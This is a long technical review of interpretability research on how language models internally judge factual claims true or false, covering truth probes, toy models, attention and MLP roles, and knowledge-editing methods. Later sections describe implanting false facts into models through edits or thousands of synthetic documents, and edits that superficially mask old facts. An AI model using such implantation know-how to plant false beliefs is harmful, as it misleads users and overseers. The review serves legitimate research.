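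| Claim | Squared length of ζ | Squared length of the state | Position entry after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known subject, correct attribute | 0 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Known subject, wrong attribute | 4 | 3 | 0.58 |
| Subject with no stored attribute, known object | 2 | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| Neither name has any stored link | 0 | 2 | 0.71 |

With a threshold of 0.64, the probe would narrowly classify every claim about the obscure town as false, including the correct one. When neither name has a stored link, the sum is zero, just as it is when the two attributes of a true claim cancel, so the probe would classify the claim as true. Real models build unfamiliar names out of familiar tokens, which have stored links of their own, so their sum would rarely be exactly zero. This case may therefore not explain the high probe scores that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad report for claims with invented names.

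If recall were merely weak, β₁ would be small and the gap between true and false claims would narrow. Vicidomini found a weaker truth signal in Qwen2.5-1.5B on facts the model often failed to complete, which is consistent with this, but other accounts predict the same result.

### Memorization before truth

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a less restricted version that learned its own name vectors and attention weights but still had no MLP. The main tests used one attention layer, 512 subjects, 512 attributes and a truth rate of 0.99.

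This model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches of 128 sequences, by which point it predicted over 99% of the attributes in true sequences. In false sequences, it still gave the second subject's correct attribute a probability near 1, despite the error about the first subject. A linear probe could separate true from false sequences only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences. Around the same time, the model began to give the correct attribute a lower probability after a false claim.

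The small gain of 0.08 bits may explain the long delay. Raising the truth rate delayed the signal further, though it still emerged at 0.999. It never emerged at exactly 1, unlike in the toy model with fixed attention. When trained only on true text, a model with learned attention attends only to the current subject, so it has no access to the first claim. Some false text therefore seems necessary in this version, although the researchers don't have a full theory of when the signal appears.

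The learned vectors cancelled in a partly different way. Along their main direction of variation, a subject's vector was roughly the negative of its correct attribute's vector, so the average of a true pair was close to zero. As in the toy model, a probe did no better than guessing before normalization but succeeded after it.

The signal mostly appeared at x′, where the model needs it to predict y′. With 64 to 256 numbers in each hidden state, the probe's final AUC ranged from 0.75 to 0.96 at x′, but never exceeded 0.62 at y, the end of the first claim. With only 32 numbers, the probe performed at chance in both places. Deeper models can form the signal earlier. In four of five training runs, a three-layer model computed the verdict at y and then copied it to x′.

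To test more realistic text, the researchers trained small transformers on CounterFact, a collection of simple factual claims. Each layer had two attention heads and an MLP, and most models had two to nine layers. The researchers made each false claim by replacing the object with another from the same relation, then paired claims so that both were true or both were false. The models again memorized first and developed a truth signal later. By the end of training, a linear probe on the final layer could separate true from false claims almost perfectly.

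This shows that the effect can survive the addition of MLPs, but not that ordinary text produces it, because the training data had the co-occurrence built in. The order of learning also doesn't establish that these models use the same cancellation, since an MLP could compare two attributes in other ways.

### Several relations, and falsehoods that people repeat

Each of the CounterFact models also learned only one relation, so it never had to select among a subject's attributes. Marie Curie, for example, was born in Poland and worked in France. If a model recalled both countries from her name with equal strength, "Marie Curie was born in Poland" and "Marie Curie was born in France" would each cancel one country and leave the other, so the two sums would have the same length. The model can tell these claims apart by comparison only if it first selects the attribute that matches the relation,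 which here is her country of birth.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* gives some evidence that a network can learn this selection as a general skill. When researchers froze a trained MLP and replaced the subject vectors with ones that encoded new facts, the MLP still selected the right attributes. A model could in principle compare the selected attribute with the stated one, but the paper studies recall, not true-or-false judgments.

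In the toy text, an attribute also counts as true if the training data usually links it to the subject, and false attributes are random. Real falsehoods are often systematic. The comparison tests whether a claim agrees with what the model has stored, so its verdict is only as accurate as that memory. If "Sydney is the capital of Australia" appears in the training data more often than the correct claim, the model may store Sydney, and the comparison would then register a match for the misconception.

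### Evidence from pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues tested two predictions of their account on Llama-3-8B, using CounterFact claims about the languages people speak. The correct language was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. A linear probe separated true from false claims with over 95% accuracy in every middle and late layer.

They then steered the model at layer 11, where the probe did best, by adding three times the difference-of-means direction to every token's state. This tended to raise the probability of the correct language, even after false sentences. The truth direction therefore seems to affect later predictions, as the toy model requires.

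Repetition might explain part of the 4.55-fold drop. If many people in the dataset speak the same language, true sentences will mention the right answer more often than false ones. A stricter test would use the same languages in both contexts and change only which person is paired with each language.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that the output of truth probes depends on the preceding sentences. Moving a premise's hidden state along the truth direction could shift a later hypothesis along the same direction. This supports the idea that models carry a verdict forward. But the probes also responded to context that was irrelevant to the claim's truth, so the models may be carrying forward something besides truth.

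Neither study shows how a pretrained model computes the verdict. A model could form a verdict in separate components and still use it to adjust its next prediction. The order of learning is a more direct check, and Ravfogel and colleagues examined it in versions of Pythia-6.9B saved during training. They placed each test claim after an entirely true or entirely false context. The entropy gap below measures how much more spread out the model's prediction was after a false context, and the AUC measures how well a probe classified the context as true or false.

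| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Entropy gap | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

Memorization and the truth signal grew together here, without the clear separation seen in the small models. The researchers suggest this happened because training keeps introducing new facts to a real model. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the prediction harder to test, since a verdict that formed independently of recall could also improve steadily. The AUC values are also noisy. The probe scored 0.38 before any training, when it should have scored about 0.5, so the 0.59 at step 3,000 may not mean much.

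In Pythia, the truth signal grew gradually over many layers, and the researchers found no evidence that normalization creates it. They call their mechanism one plausible route, probably not the only one, and think real models are unlikely to use it. The broader idea could still carry over, that a model combines a recalled attribute with a stated one and the result differs when they match. Attention would have to bring the two together, which is compatible with Vicidomini's finding that attention contributes more to the truth signal than MLP layers do at the layer where truth is easiest to read.

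### Predictions that could separate comparison from an independent verdict

One proposed test of whether separate components form the verdict is to damage them and see whether the model can still complete the sentence. The toy model shows why this test is insufficient. If researchers set W to zero for attributes only, the model can still complete "Surat" with "India", but it can no longer give a verdict because ζ has the same length whatever country the claim names. This happens even though the model had formed its verdict by comparing the recalled country with the stated one.

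The reverse result would be much more informative. If researchers removed everything a model had retrieved about both Surat and the stated country, and its verdict stayed accurate, a comparison could not explain that accuracy, because nothing would be left to compare. Researchers would have to remove both because the equation for ζ also includes the subject that the model recalls from the object.

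Editing a stored fact gives a finer test. Suppose an edit links Surat to Peru but leaves the link from India back to Surat intact. With all coefficients at 1, "Surat India" and "Surat Peru" both give ζ a squared length of 2, so the model rates them equally. If each country is linked to 100 cities, the link back to Surat matters little, and the squared lengths almost reverse, to about 3 for India and 1 for Peru. Under the comparison account, an edit should therefore at least weaken the original verdict. A verdict that did not depend on the edited link would stay the same.

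The two accounts also predict different results for facts that a model learns late in training. Once the toy model has learned to subtract each attribute as it appears, it only has to store a link from a new town to India for "India" to partly cancel after that town's name. The model should then be able to judge the claim as soon as it has stored the link, without the long delay that preceded its first verdicts. If it had to learn the verdict separately, it might be unable to judge a newly stored fact for some time. Researchers could test this by adding new facts to a trained model and measuring the strength of the stored link and the probe's score after each training step.

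## Where in the network the verdict forms

A model can't judge "Surat is located in India" until it reads "India", whether it compares India with the country it has stored for Surat or forms its verdict separately. Timing alone therefore can't show how the model reaches the verdict, so researchers have also tried to identify the components that produce it.

### From the changed word to the answer

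In their 2023 patching experiment on LLaMA-13B, Marks and Tegmark swapped hidden states between the false claim that "uno" means "floor" and its true version. Before this claim, the prompt gave other translations already labelled TRUE or FALSE. After each swap they recorded

PD = P(TRUE) − P(FALSE)

for the next word. If putting a state from the true version into the false one raises PD, the model uses information in that state for its answer. (The paper's text and a figure caption give opposite directions for the swap, but only the caption's direction fits this rule.)

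The changed word mattered first, in the early layers. The token that closes the claim mattered next, in layers 7 to 13, followed by the end of the prompt. The states at the end of the prompt contained the answer, since converting them into a ranking of the vocabulary put "true", "True" and "TRUE" at the top. LLaMA-2-13B showed the same order, with the closing token mattering in layers 8 to 14 of 40.

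The experiment can't rule out that the model computes the truth value at the object, rather than at the closing token as Marks and Tegmark suggest. A swap at "floor" replaces both the word and anything the model has computed about it, so the same pattern would appear if the verdict formed there and then moved to the closing token.

Steering confirms that the states in layers 7 to 13 influence the answer. When Marks and Tegmark subtracted a truth direction from these states as LLaMA-13B read true translations, the model's answer changed, on average, from TRUE with 77% probability to FALSE with 92%. The direction came from claims about cities, so it wasn't specific to translation.

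The answer seems to form in later layers. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) asked five Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 2 to 14 billion parameters to answer Yes or No to simple claims about cities, chemical symbols and animals. For each layer and each of the last five tokens of the prompt, they learned a direction whose removal should turn a correct Yes into a No. The directions worked best at the final token, in layers 60–75% of the way through the network. In those layers, removing a single direction changed over 98% of the answers in every model.

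In LLaMA-2-13B, the layers that Marks and Tegmark identified at the claim's closing token are only 20–35% of the way through the network. The two results are compatible if the model forms an internal verdict at the end of the claim and turns it into a stated verdict later, at the end of the prompt. Yu and colleagues provide only indirect support for this, since they did not search most of the claim's tokens. They also removed each direction from every layer and token at once, so their results show where a useful direction can be found but not where the model uses it.

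### A match signal before a truth signal

A claim that a city is located in a country is true exactly when the city and country match. Negation separates truth from matching, so "Surat is not located in India" is false even though Surat and India match.

Marks and Tegmark compared plain and negated claims about cities in several layers of LLaMA-13B. For each set, they looked at the direction from false claims to true ones. Layer 6 showed no useful structure. At layer 8 the two directions were opposite, and by layer 10 they were at right angles.

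Two entries of the hidden state would be enough to reproduce this pattern, if one were +1 when the names match and −1 when they don't, and the other were +1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one. When only the match entry is active, the direction from false to true is (2, 0) for plain claims and the opposite, (−2, 0), for negated ones. Once both entries are active, the directions are (2, 2) and (−2, 2), which are at right angles. Marks and Tegmark give much the same explanation, but they describe the early signal only as a feature that correlates with truth in plain claims and with falsehood in negated ones.

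Vicidomini found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-1.5B. At layer 14 of 28, a direction fitted to plain claims ranked new plain claims with an AUC of 0.981, but negated ones with an AUC of 0.079, which means it scored a false negated claim above a true one about 92% of the time. The directions for plain and negated claims had a cosine of −0.415, where −1 means opposite and 0 means at right angles. In the two-number picture, this would make the match entry about 1.6 times as large as the truth entry. Layer 14 already contained some information about truth, since the average of the two directions ranked negated claims with an AUC of 0.954.

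The comparison hypothesis predicts this order, in which the model first registers whether the names match and then accounts for "not". But a match signal could also reflect a general association between Surat and India, without the model retrieving the city's country. Many truth directions are derived only from plain claims, so they may largely measure one of these two kinds of match.

### Attention and MLP output at the full stop

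In a July 2026 preprint, Vicidomini examined 14 models from six families, with up to about 3 billion parameters each, to find which components produce the signal. For each model, he took 250 pairs of plain claims from CounterFact that differed only in the object, and added a full stop to every sentence.

Both sentences end in a full stop, so their last token is the same and the measurement can't simply pick up the object's identity. Leaving out the full stop would also make the truth signal look simpler than it is. A probe that used the whole state beat a single direction by an average of 0.094 AUC with the full stop, but by only 0.016 without it.

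Each layer, or block, adds its attention and MLP outputs to the residual stream, so Vicidomini could examine the two outputs separately. In each model, he chose the block after which a single direction in the full residual stream best separated true from false claims. This block was between about 36% and 63% of the way through the network. He then fitted one direction to the block's attention output and another to its MLP output. The table gives the AUC of each direction in five of the models.

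| Model | Whole state | Attention output | MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.792 | 0.845 | 0.734 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0.842 | 0.865 | 0.859 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.787 | 0.887 | 0.814 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.776 | 0.895 | 0.815 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.612 | 0.674 | 0.613 |

The attention output had the highest AUC in all 14 models. It scored higher than the whole state, which also contains much information unrelated to the claim's truth. Vicidomini counts a difference between components as real only if it is at least 0.03 and clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. The difference meets this standard in ten models. The exceptions are the three Qwen models with 3 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned Gemma model.

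This test favors attention. An MLP layer at the full stop processes only that token's vector, which starts out identical in both sentences, so the layer cannot respond to the claim's truth until an attention head has copied something from an earlier token. We should therefore expect attention to bring in the signal under any of the hypotheses.

The result also doesn't show what the heads copied. They might have copied a finished verdict from "India", or the two countries for a later layer to compare. Vicidomini measured the components only at the full stop, so his results don't show what the MLP layers at "Surat" contributed.

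### How later MLP layers weaken the signal

A component can also push the hidden state toward the true or the false side of a truth direction. To measure this, Vicidomini projected each component's output onto the direction and subtracted the average for false claims from the average for true ones. A positive difference means the component moves true and false claims further apart along the direction, and a negative one means it moves them closer together.

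At the peak, the MLP output increased the separation in 13 of the 14 models and reduced it in Phi-2. Phi-2 runs attention and the MLP in parallel, while the other models run them one after the other. One block after the peak, the MLP output reduced the separation in all 14 models.

Vicidomini showed that the MLP layers' apparent reversal of role at the peak was partly an artifact of the measurement. He had fitted the truth direction to the state after the MLP had added its output, which biased the direction towards agreeing with that output. When he fitted it at other blocks, the reversal again came one block after the one he used. When he fitted it to the state just before the MLP, the MLP generally reduced the separation straight away, while attention increased it. Near the peak in Llama-3.2-3B, attention increased the separation by 1.63 standard deviations and the MLP reduced it by 1.43.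 The larger of two Granite models did not follow this pattern, perhaps because its MLP layers send different inputs to different sub-networks.

Vicidomini tested what each component does to the signal in nine models by switching off either the MLP or the attention output in the three blocks after the peak. He refitted the truth direction each time. The table shows the AUC for four of the models.

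| Model | Before the three blocks | After them | After them, MLP off | After them, attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.793 | 0.712 | 0.815 | 0.708 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.748 | 0.574 | 0.785 | 0.536 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.785 | 0.740 | 0.847 | 0.593 |
| Granite 3B | 0.682 | 0.570 | 0.701 | 0.581 |

Switching off the MLP raised the final AUC in all nine models. The paper's table shows gains of between 0.05 and 0.21, but its text gives the smallest gain as 0.019. The AUC also ended up higher than before the three blocks, so attention was still adding to the signal. But some of the recovered signal lay along a new direction. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the AUC with the MLP off was 0.815 with a refitted direction and 0.757 with the original one.

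Vicidomini ran a more precise test that removed only the part of the MLP output that lay along the truth direction. This made the truth signal easier to read in 17 of 18 cases across six models, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. But the average gain was only 0.014 AUC, so this part of the output explains little of the decline after the peak. His significance test also treats the 18 cases as independent, although they come from only six models.

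In three models, keeping only the part of the MLP output along the truth direction lowered the AUC for reading the truth signal in later layers by 0.02 to 0.03. Later blocks must therefore turn some of the removed output back into a truth signal.

Vicidomini measured how easily a probe could read the verdict, not whether the model's answers changed. The late decline may occur because the model is preparing to predict the next word, and the truth of the last sentence often helps little with that. If attention has already copied the verdict elsewhere by then, the decline at the full stop may not affect the answer.

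### Do models check claims and grade texts with the same components?

In their circuit study, Feldhus and colleagues traced, through the whole network, the connections that models use to grade texts. They then checked how many of the same components the models use to verify claims.

Their method starts with two prompts that call for different answers. For every connection between an earlier component S and a later component R, it estimates

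importance ≈ (S₁ − S₂) · ∇R

Here S₁ and S₂ are the outputs of S on the two prompts, and ∇R measures how strongly the final answer responds to small changes in the input to R. A connection scores highly if what it carries differs between the prompts and affects the answer. The score estimates the effect of patching each connection separately, which would take far more computation. The researchers then kept the 100 or 200 most important connections.

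The researchers looked for components that evaluate text regardless of the answer format. For each grading task, they traced one circuit for giving a rating from 1 to 5 and another for choosing a label such as yes or no. The components in both circuits formed the evaluator for that task. The components common to the evaluators for grammar, logical inference and sentence similarity formed the shared evaluation circuit.

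They then traced how two models verified claims from CREAK, a dataset of true and false claims about entities, many of which require common sense to check. The table shows what percentage of the shared evaluation circuit also appeared in the CREAK circuit. A random set of components of the same size would cover about 5%.

| Pairs of CREAK prompts | Connections kept | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
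| 100 | 100 | 82% | 36% |
| 100 | 200 | 92% | 49% |
| 200 | 100 | 71% | 40% |
| 200 | 200 | 78% | 64% |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that checking claims relies on the evaluation circuit much more in Gemma than in Qwen. They don't know why, but they suggest differences in training data, later training, attention sparsity and normalization placement as possible causes. Some of the gap may also be noise, since with 200 connections it shrank from 43 percentage points to 14 when the researchers doubled the number of pairs.

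When the researchers zeroed Gemma's shared evaluation components, its accuracy on CREAK fell only from 80.5% to 79.5%, and the corresponding test on Qwen didn't lower accuracy. The overlap therefore doesn't show that Gemma needs these components to check claims. The model may have other routes to the answer, or the tracing method may overstate the importance of some connections. The two tests may also have covered different sets of components, since the researchers zeroed seven in Gemma, but the percentages in the overlap test would fit a set of 17 or 37.

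Answering a true-or-false question takes both knowledge and judgment, so if accuracy falls after an ablation, the model may have lost either one. Feldhus and colleagues therefore added a cloze test, which requires recall but no verdict. The model completes sentences such as "The capital of X is" without seeing any candidate answers. The test used 300 facts from PopQA, a dataset of questions about entities.

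In Gemma-3-12B, zeroing the shared evaluation components lowered cloze accuracy from 60.3% to 49.7%, while zeroing the same number of random components of the same type gave an average accuracy of 62.9%. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma model showed a similar loss. Some components Gemma uses to evaluate text therefore also support recall.

Those components appear to be MLP layers. Zeroing only the three attention heads in the Gemma-3-12B circuit left cloze accuracy at 60.0% but lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about clinical knowledge from 79% to 63%. In this model, the circuit's MLP layers therefore seem to help supply facts, while the heads help choose between answers. But zeroing those heads lowered accuracy on CREAK by only 2.5 points, so they can't be essential for judging single claims.

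The cloze test is less informative for Qwen2.5-7B. Zeroing the model's evaluation components reduced accuracy from 44.7% to 4.7%, but zeroing random components reduced it to 3.4%. Recall was almost gone in both conditions, so the test could hardly have detected whether recall depends on the evaluation circuit. Feldhus and colleagues nevertheless take the result as evidence that it does not.

### What happens when the stated answer is wrong

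A false claim contains a word that conflicts with the attribute the model has stored. Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, traced the effect of such words layer by layer in four models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. The 300 prompts covered transport, medicine and finance. To one prompt, about the number to dial for an ambulance in the US, Marín added either the correct answer, 911, or the British number, 999.

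In LLaMA-2 13B, the cosine similarity between the hidden states for right and wrong answers fell from 0.99 before the first layer to 0.49 about a third of the way through, then rose to 0.94 by the end. Mistral 7B behaved similarly, and StableLM-2 1.6B showed a smaller drop. Marín also measured how far each answer moved the hidden state from its value for the prompt alone. Right and wrong answers moved it in different directions, but the distances were within 3% of each other.

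In the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues, a false claim leaves a longer vector than a true one before normalization. Marín's result shows no sign of such a difference in these larger models, but it doesn't rule one out, because cancellation might affect only a small part of the hidden state.

Marín also converted the hidden states at each layer into word probabilities and calculated

κ = P(correct answer) / (P(correct answer) + P(wrong answer))

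After a wrong answer, κ fell as low as 0.08 in the two larger models, at 85–91% of their depth. After a correct answer, it rose to between 0.77 and 0.90. The paper interprets the drop as active suppression of the correct answer. But in both cases the hidden state favoured the word the model had just read, so a lingering trace of that word could explain both results without any role for stored facts. Marín also notes that the models seem to reinforce the word they are processing.

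The same problem affects the similarity measurements. Because the two inputs end in different words, their hidden states can differ even if the model doesn't judge either answer. Marín included control prompts where the choice of word did not depend on factual knowledge, and in LLaMA-2 13B the similarity still fell to 0.59 on these, so factual prompts account for only a modest extra drop. Oddly, two different words also had a similarity of 0.99 before the first layer, which the paper doesn't explain. Vicidomini's sentences avoid the problem of different final words because they all end in a full stop.

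Marín found no sign of these effects in Qwen2 1.5B and suggests that they emerge only in slightly larger models. But the paper reports a probe result for only one "valid layer" of this model, which may indicate a technical fault. Vicidomini read a truth signal from a newer Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters, at an AUC of about 0.70, so there doesn't seem to be a general threshold at this size.

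The attention measurements may be more relevant to how a verdict forms. Marín marked the words that determined the correct answer, such as "US", and the words that only provided context, such as "ambulance". In LLaMA-2 13B, the determining words received 62% of the attention to marked words when the model answered correctly and 46% when it answered wrongly. Attention could be bringing matching information together. But "911" may direct attention to "US" simply because the two often occur together.

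Attention heads can also act directly on a word that contradicts a stored fact. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can continue with the stored fact, Apple, or repeat the false claim. Across 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small favoured the stored fact only 4% of the time, and Pythia-6.9B 30%.

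Two of GPT-2's 144 attention heads accounted for about 70% of the heads' total push towards the stored fact. They mainly attended to "Google" and lowered its score, rather than retrieving "Apple" from "iPhone". Multiplying their attention to that word by five made the stored fact win in about half the cases. Changing three heads in Pythia had a similar effect.

These heads may not be detecting that "Google" is wrong, or using the stored fact at all. Ortu and colleagues note that earlier work found the same two GPT-2 heads suppress copying in general, so they might lower the score of "Apple" just as much after a true claim. To find out, researchers would need to measure what the heads do when the first sentence is correct.

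Such heads could provide part of a comparison even without detecting errors. The toy model subtracts each attribute after it appears, which cancels the recalled attribute when the two match. The GPT-2 heads do something similar by lowering the score of a word already in the text. However, they are in the last two layers and act when the model is about to predict the next word, which is probably too late to produce a verdict that a probe can read in the middle layers.

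### Does a different location mean a separate verdict?

The experiments on recall found that MLP layers at the subject's last token supply many of its attributes. The truth signal appears at the end of the claim and comes more from attention than from MLP layers. Both findings are compatible with the model comparing the claim with what it recalls. The MLP layers at "Surat" could supply India, and attention could later bring that attribute together with the country named in the claim. The verdict would then depend on recall, even though a different component produced it at a different token.

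Two processes can also use the same component without one depending on the other. An MLP layer contains many entries, and a model could use some of them to recall facts and others to judge claims. The overlap in Gemma is therefore limited evidence for the comparison hypothesis. The overlap is also between components that check claims and components that grade texts, and only the cloze test connects the grading components to recall. Feldhus and colleagues did not trace how a model recalls a fact and how it judges a claim about the same fact, which would be a more direct comparison.

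The early match signal seems to be the best evidence here that the verdict uses stored links. If a model judged truth directly, we would have little reason to expect it to group "Surat is located in India" with its negation before separating them. But the match signal might come from a link that runs from India to Surat, or from a loose association that doesn't distinguish a city's country from other places connected with the city.

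Patching the subject is unlikely to show whether the verdict depends on the country the model has stored for a city. If researchers replaced the hidden state at "Surat" with the one for Lima and the model then rejected the claim that Surat is in India, this would show that the verdict depends on information at the subject. But that hidden state contains both the city's identity and its country, and a separate process could use the identity alone. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to change the country the model has stored for Surat while leaving the rest of what it has stored about the city intact.

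## Whether changing a stored fact changes the verdict

Researchers can edit a model's weights to change the country it has stored for Surat, then check whether its verdict on "Surat is located in India" changes too. This is the most direct test of whether the model uses the stored country to reach its verdict, but edits are rarely precise enough to give a clear answer.

### How a localised edit works

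ROME, the editing method that Meng and colleagues introduced alongside causal tracing, changes the second matrix W of a single MLP layer, which converts a key k into a value Wk. To link Surat to Peru, a researcher would:

1. choose a layer that matters for recalling facts about the subject;
2. record the key k* that the layer produces at the last token of "Surat";
3. search for a value v* that makes the model complete "Surat is located in" with "Peru";
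4. change W so that k* produces v*, while other keys produce nearly the same values as before.

The simplest change that does this is

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ / (k*ᵀk*)

Multiplying W′ by k* gives v*, and a key at right angles to k* gives the same value as before. But if a key has the same length as k* and a cosine of 0.6 to it, as another Indian city's key might, its value receives 60% of the change and moves partway towards Peru. ROME's full formula limits this side effect by accounting for keys that are common in ordinary text. MEMIT, a later method, spreads the change over several layers and can edit thousands of facts at once. AlphaEdit builds on MEMIT and is designed to allow only changes that preserve existing knowledge, as represented by keys from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text.

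None of these steps involves truth, since the search in step 3 only requires the model to produce "Peru". The edit also targets only what the model retrieves at "Surat". A link from India back to Surat can therefore remain and produce a tie between the two countries, as in the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues.

Researchers can instead fine-tune the model on documents, which means continuing its ordinary training on many texts that assert the new fact. This can change any of the weights they train. The texts can mention Surat and Peru in either order and describe consequences of the new fact. A changed verdict is therefore more likely, but it is harder to interpret because the training may alter much more than one link.

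### Editing the judgment itself

In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023), Gupta, Mondal and colleagues directly edited the true-or-false judgments of GPT-2 Large and GPT-2 XL. They first fine-tuned both models to label short statements as True or False. The statements, such as "Soil absorbs oil" (true) and "Tree kick ball" (false), were about common sense rather than named entities.

Before fine-tuning, the models labelled the statements poorly and causal tracing found no clear pattern. After fine-tuning, the label depended on particular states at the subject, verb and object. Gupta and colleagues then used MEMIT to correct wrong labels. Editing only at the subject, as MEMIT does for facts, worked poorly, so they also tried edits at the verb and object and searched over more layers. With these changes, the edited GPT-2 XL had F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy) 10.97%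 and 10.73% higher on the two datasets than models repaired by further fine-tuning.

A small change to MLP weights can therefore alter a true-or-false answer. But the edits targeted the label, so they don't show whether the model derives the label from a stored attribute. The researchers could have tested this by checking whether changing the label on "Soil absorbs oil" also changed how the model completed "Soil absorbs". They checked paraphrases and related reasoning steps, but these were also statements for the model to label true or false. The initial fine-tuning may also have created the link between those states and the label.

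### Comparing edits with documents

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and then measured its verdicts. The model is much larger than most models studied in this field.

| Category | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. |
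| Before the model's training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022. |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariffs within days. |

The researchers used AlphaEdit for the localised edits. They split each fact's detailed background story into single-sentence claims and edited each claim into the model separately. For the document method, another language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other texts that treated the fact as true. These came to about 20 million tokens per fact, and the researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages.

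They then trained a truth probe on 200 statements about entities' categories, such as company or plant. They applied it to two-option questions about each implanted fact, pairing each question once with the new answer and once with the original. The new fact passed a question only if the probe classified the new answer as true and the original as false.

After document training, the facts passed at a high rate in every category except the egregious one. Document training therefore changed the model's internal verdict as well as its answers, for both the new claim and the old one. Slocum and colleagues do not claim a high pass rate for AlphaEdit, which performed poorly across their tests.

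The change also seems specific to the implanted fact, rather than a general tendency to accept claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 documents each, implanting one false fact per version. They used a Jacobian lens, which converts hidden states from the middle layers into words, to measure how strongly words like "false" and "incorrect" appeared. These words appeared when a model processed other false facts, but not when it processed the one it was trained on.

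These results fit the comparison hypothesis, but they don't establish it. Thousands of documents asserting the same claim could change separately stored verdicts as well as the stored attribute. The probe also reads the hidden state at the end of the chosen answer, so it may partly measure which option the model would pick.

A stricter test found that many implanted facts still differed from real knowledge. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 more to the test without implanting them. For each fact, they trained a probe on the other 59 to separate true from false, then tested it on that fact. The probe classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. With document training, it classified as true all the falsehoods from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it.

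That doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieved the others. The probe partly responded to how normal or surprising a text was, and the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than web text did. The implanted true facts were meant to control for such traces, but may not have done so fully.

### Stated verdicts under challenge

In reality, 59% of Kansas voters rejected the amendment, but in the implanted version it passed by 52% to 48%. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. The document-trained model still answered that the amendment had passed, while the AlphaEdit model answered that voters had defeated it.

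The general pattern was the same in four-turn debates with another model, where document-trained models usually kept the implanted fact. Longer reasoning also made little difference. In tests with six of the facts, Qwen3-32B switched sides partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

The prior plausibility of a fact mattered more. On most measures, the probability that the original model gave to the false option explained around 60% of the variation in how well document training worked. The number of documents also mattered, and the model usually learned the new fact from between 2,000 and 10,000 of them. For one egregiously false claim, about comments in computer code, repeating 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones lowered the share of answers consistent with the claim from 80% to 50%.

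We can't infer much about verdicts from AlphaEdit's failure. The edited model also rarely used the new facts in related tasks, so its recall may not have changed enough to change the verdict. AlphaEdit works best on facts with a short subject and object, and these stories were hard to compress into that form.

The gravity fact is more puzzling because the document-trained model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Training had changed the law the model applied without changing its verdict, at least in that setting. The model might judge claims separately from recalling them, or training might have left the original law in place and the request for criticism brought it back.

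### Why the old fact can survive

An edited model can give the new answer to one prompt and still give the old answer to another. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. For example, they edited Llama 3 8B to complete "The President of the United States is" with Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden. The edit worked on that prompt, but when they put "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" in front of it, the model answered Biden again.

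They tested three kinds of prefix: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated, and a question like the one about Biden. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B returned to the old answer.

| Method | Summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

These percentages overstate how often edits fail in general, because Xie and colleagues selected cases where the old answer had returned. The model may also have copied some of the answers from the prefix, which is always about the old answer and usually names it.

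Their analysis of the layers suggests that attention in later layers brings the old answer back at the end of the prompt. With a prefix, the new answer was weaker at the subject's last token in the early and middle layers, but it still ranked above the old one. The old answer overtook it only at the end of the prompt.

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, provide better evidence that the original fact survives an edit, because they test for it without mentioning the old answer. To find a small set of weights that many edits depend on, they used 3,000 edits to train a single mask that sets some of the edited layer's weights to zero. They then applied the mask to edits of other facts, and counted an edit as reversed if the model gave the original object a higher probability than the new one.

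| Model | Method | Weights removed | Unseen edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 10.0% | 82% |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 4.5% | 74% |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | ROME | 10.0% | 79% |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | MEMIT | 8.8% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME | 15.3% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MEMIT | 7.9% | 70% |

The mask was not trained on these facts, so the original answers almost certainly came from weights that remained in the model. In 60–78% of cases, the model's top prediction also matched the unedited model's, which is a stricter measure than comparing two objects.

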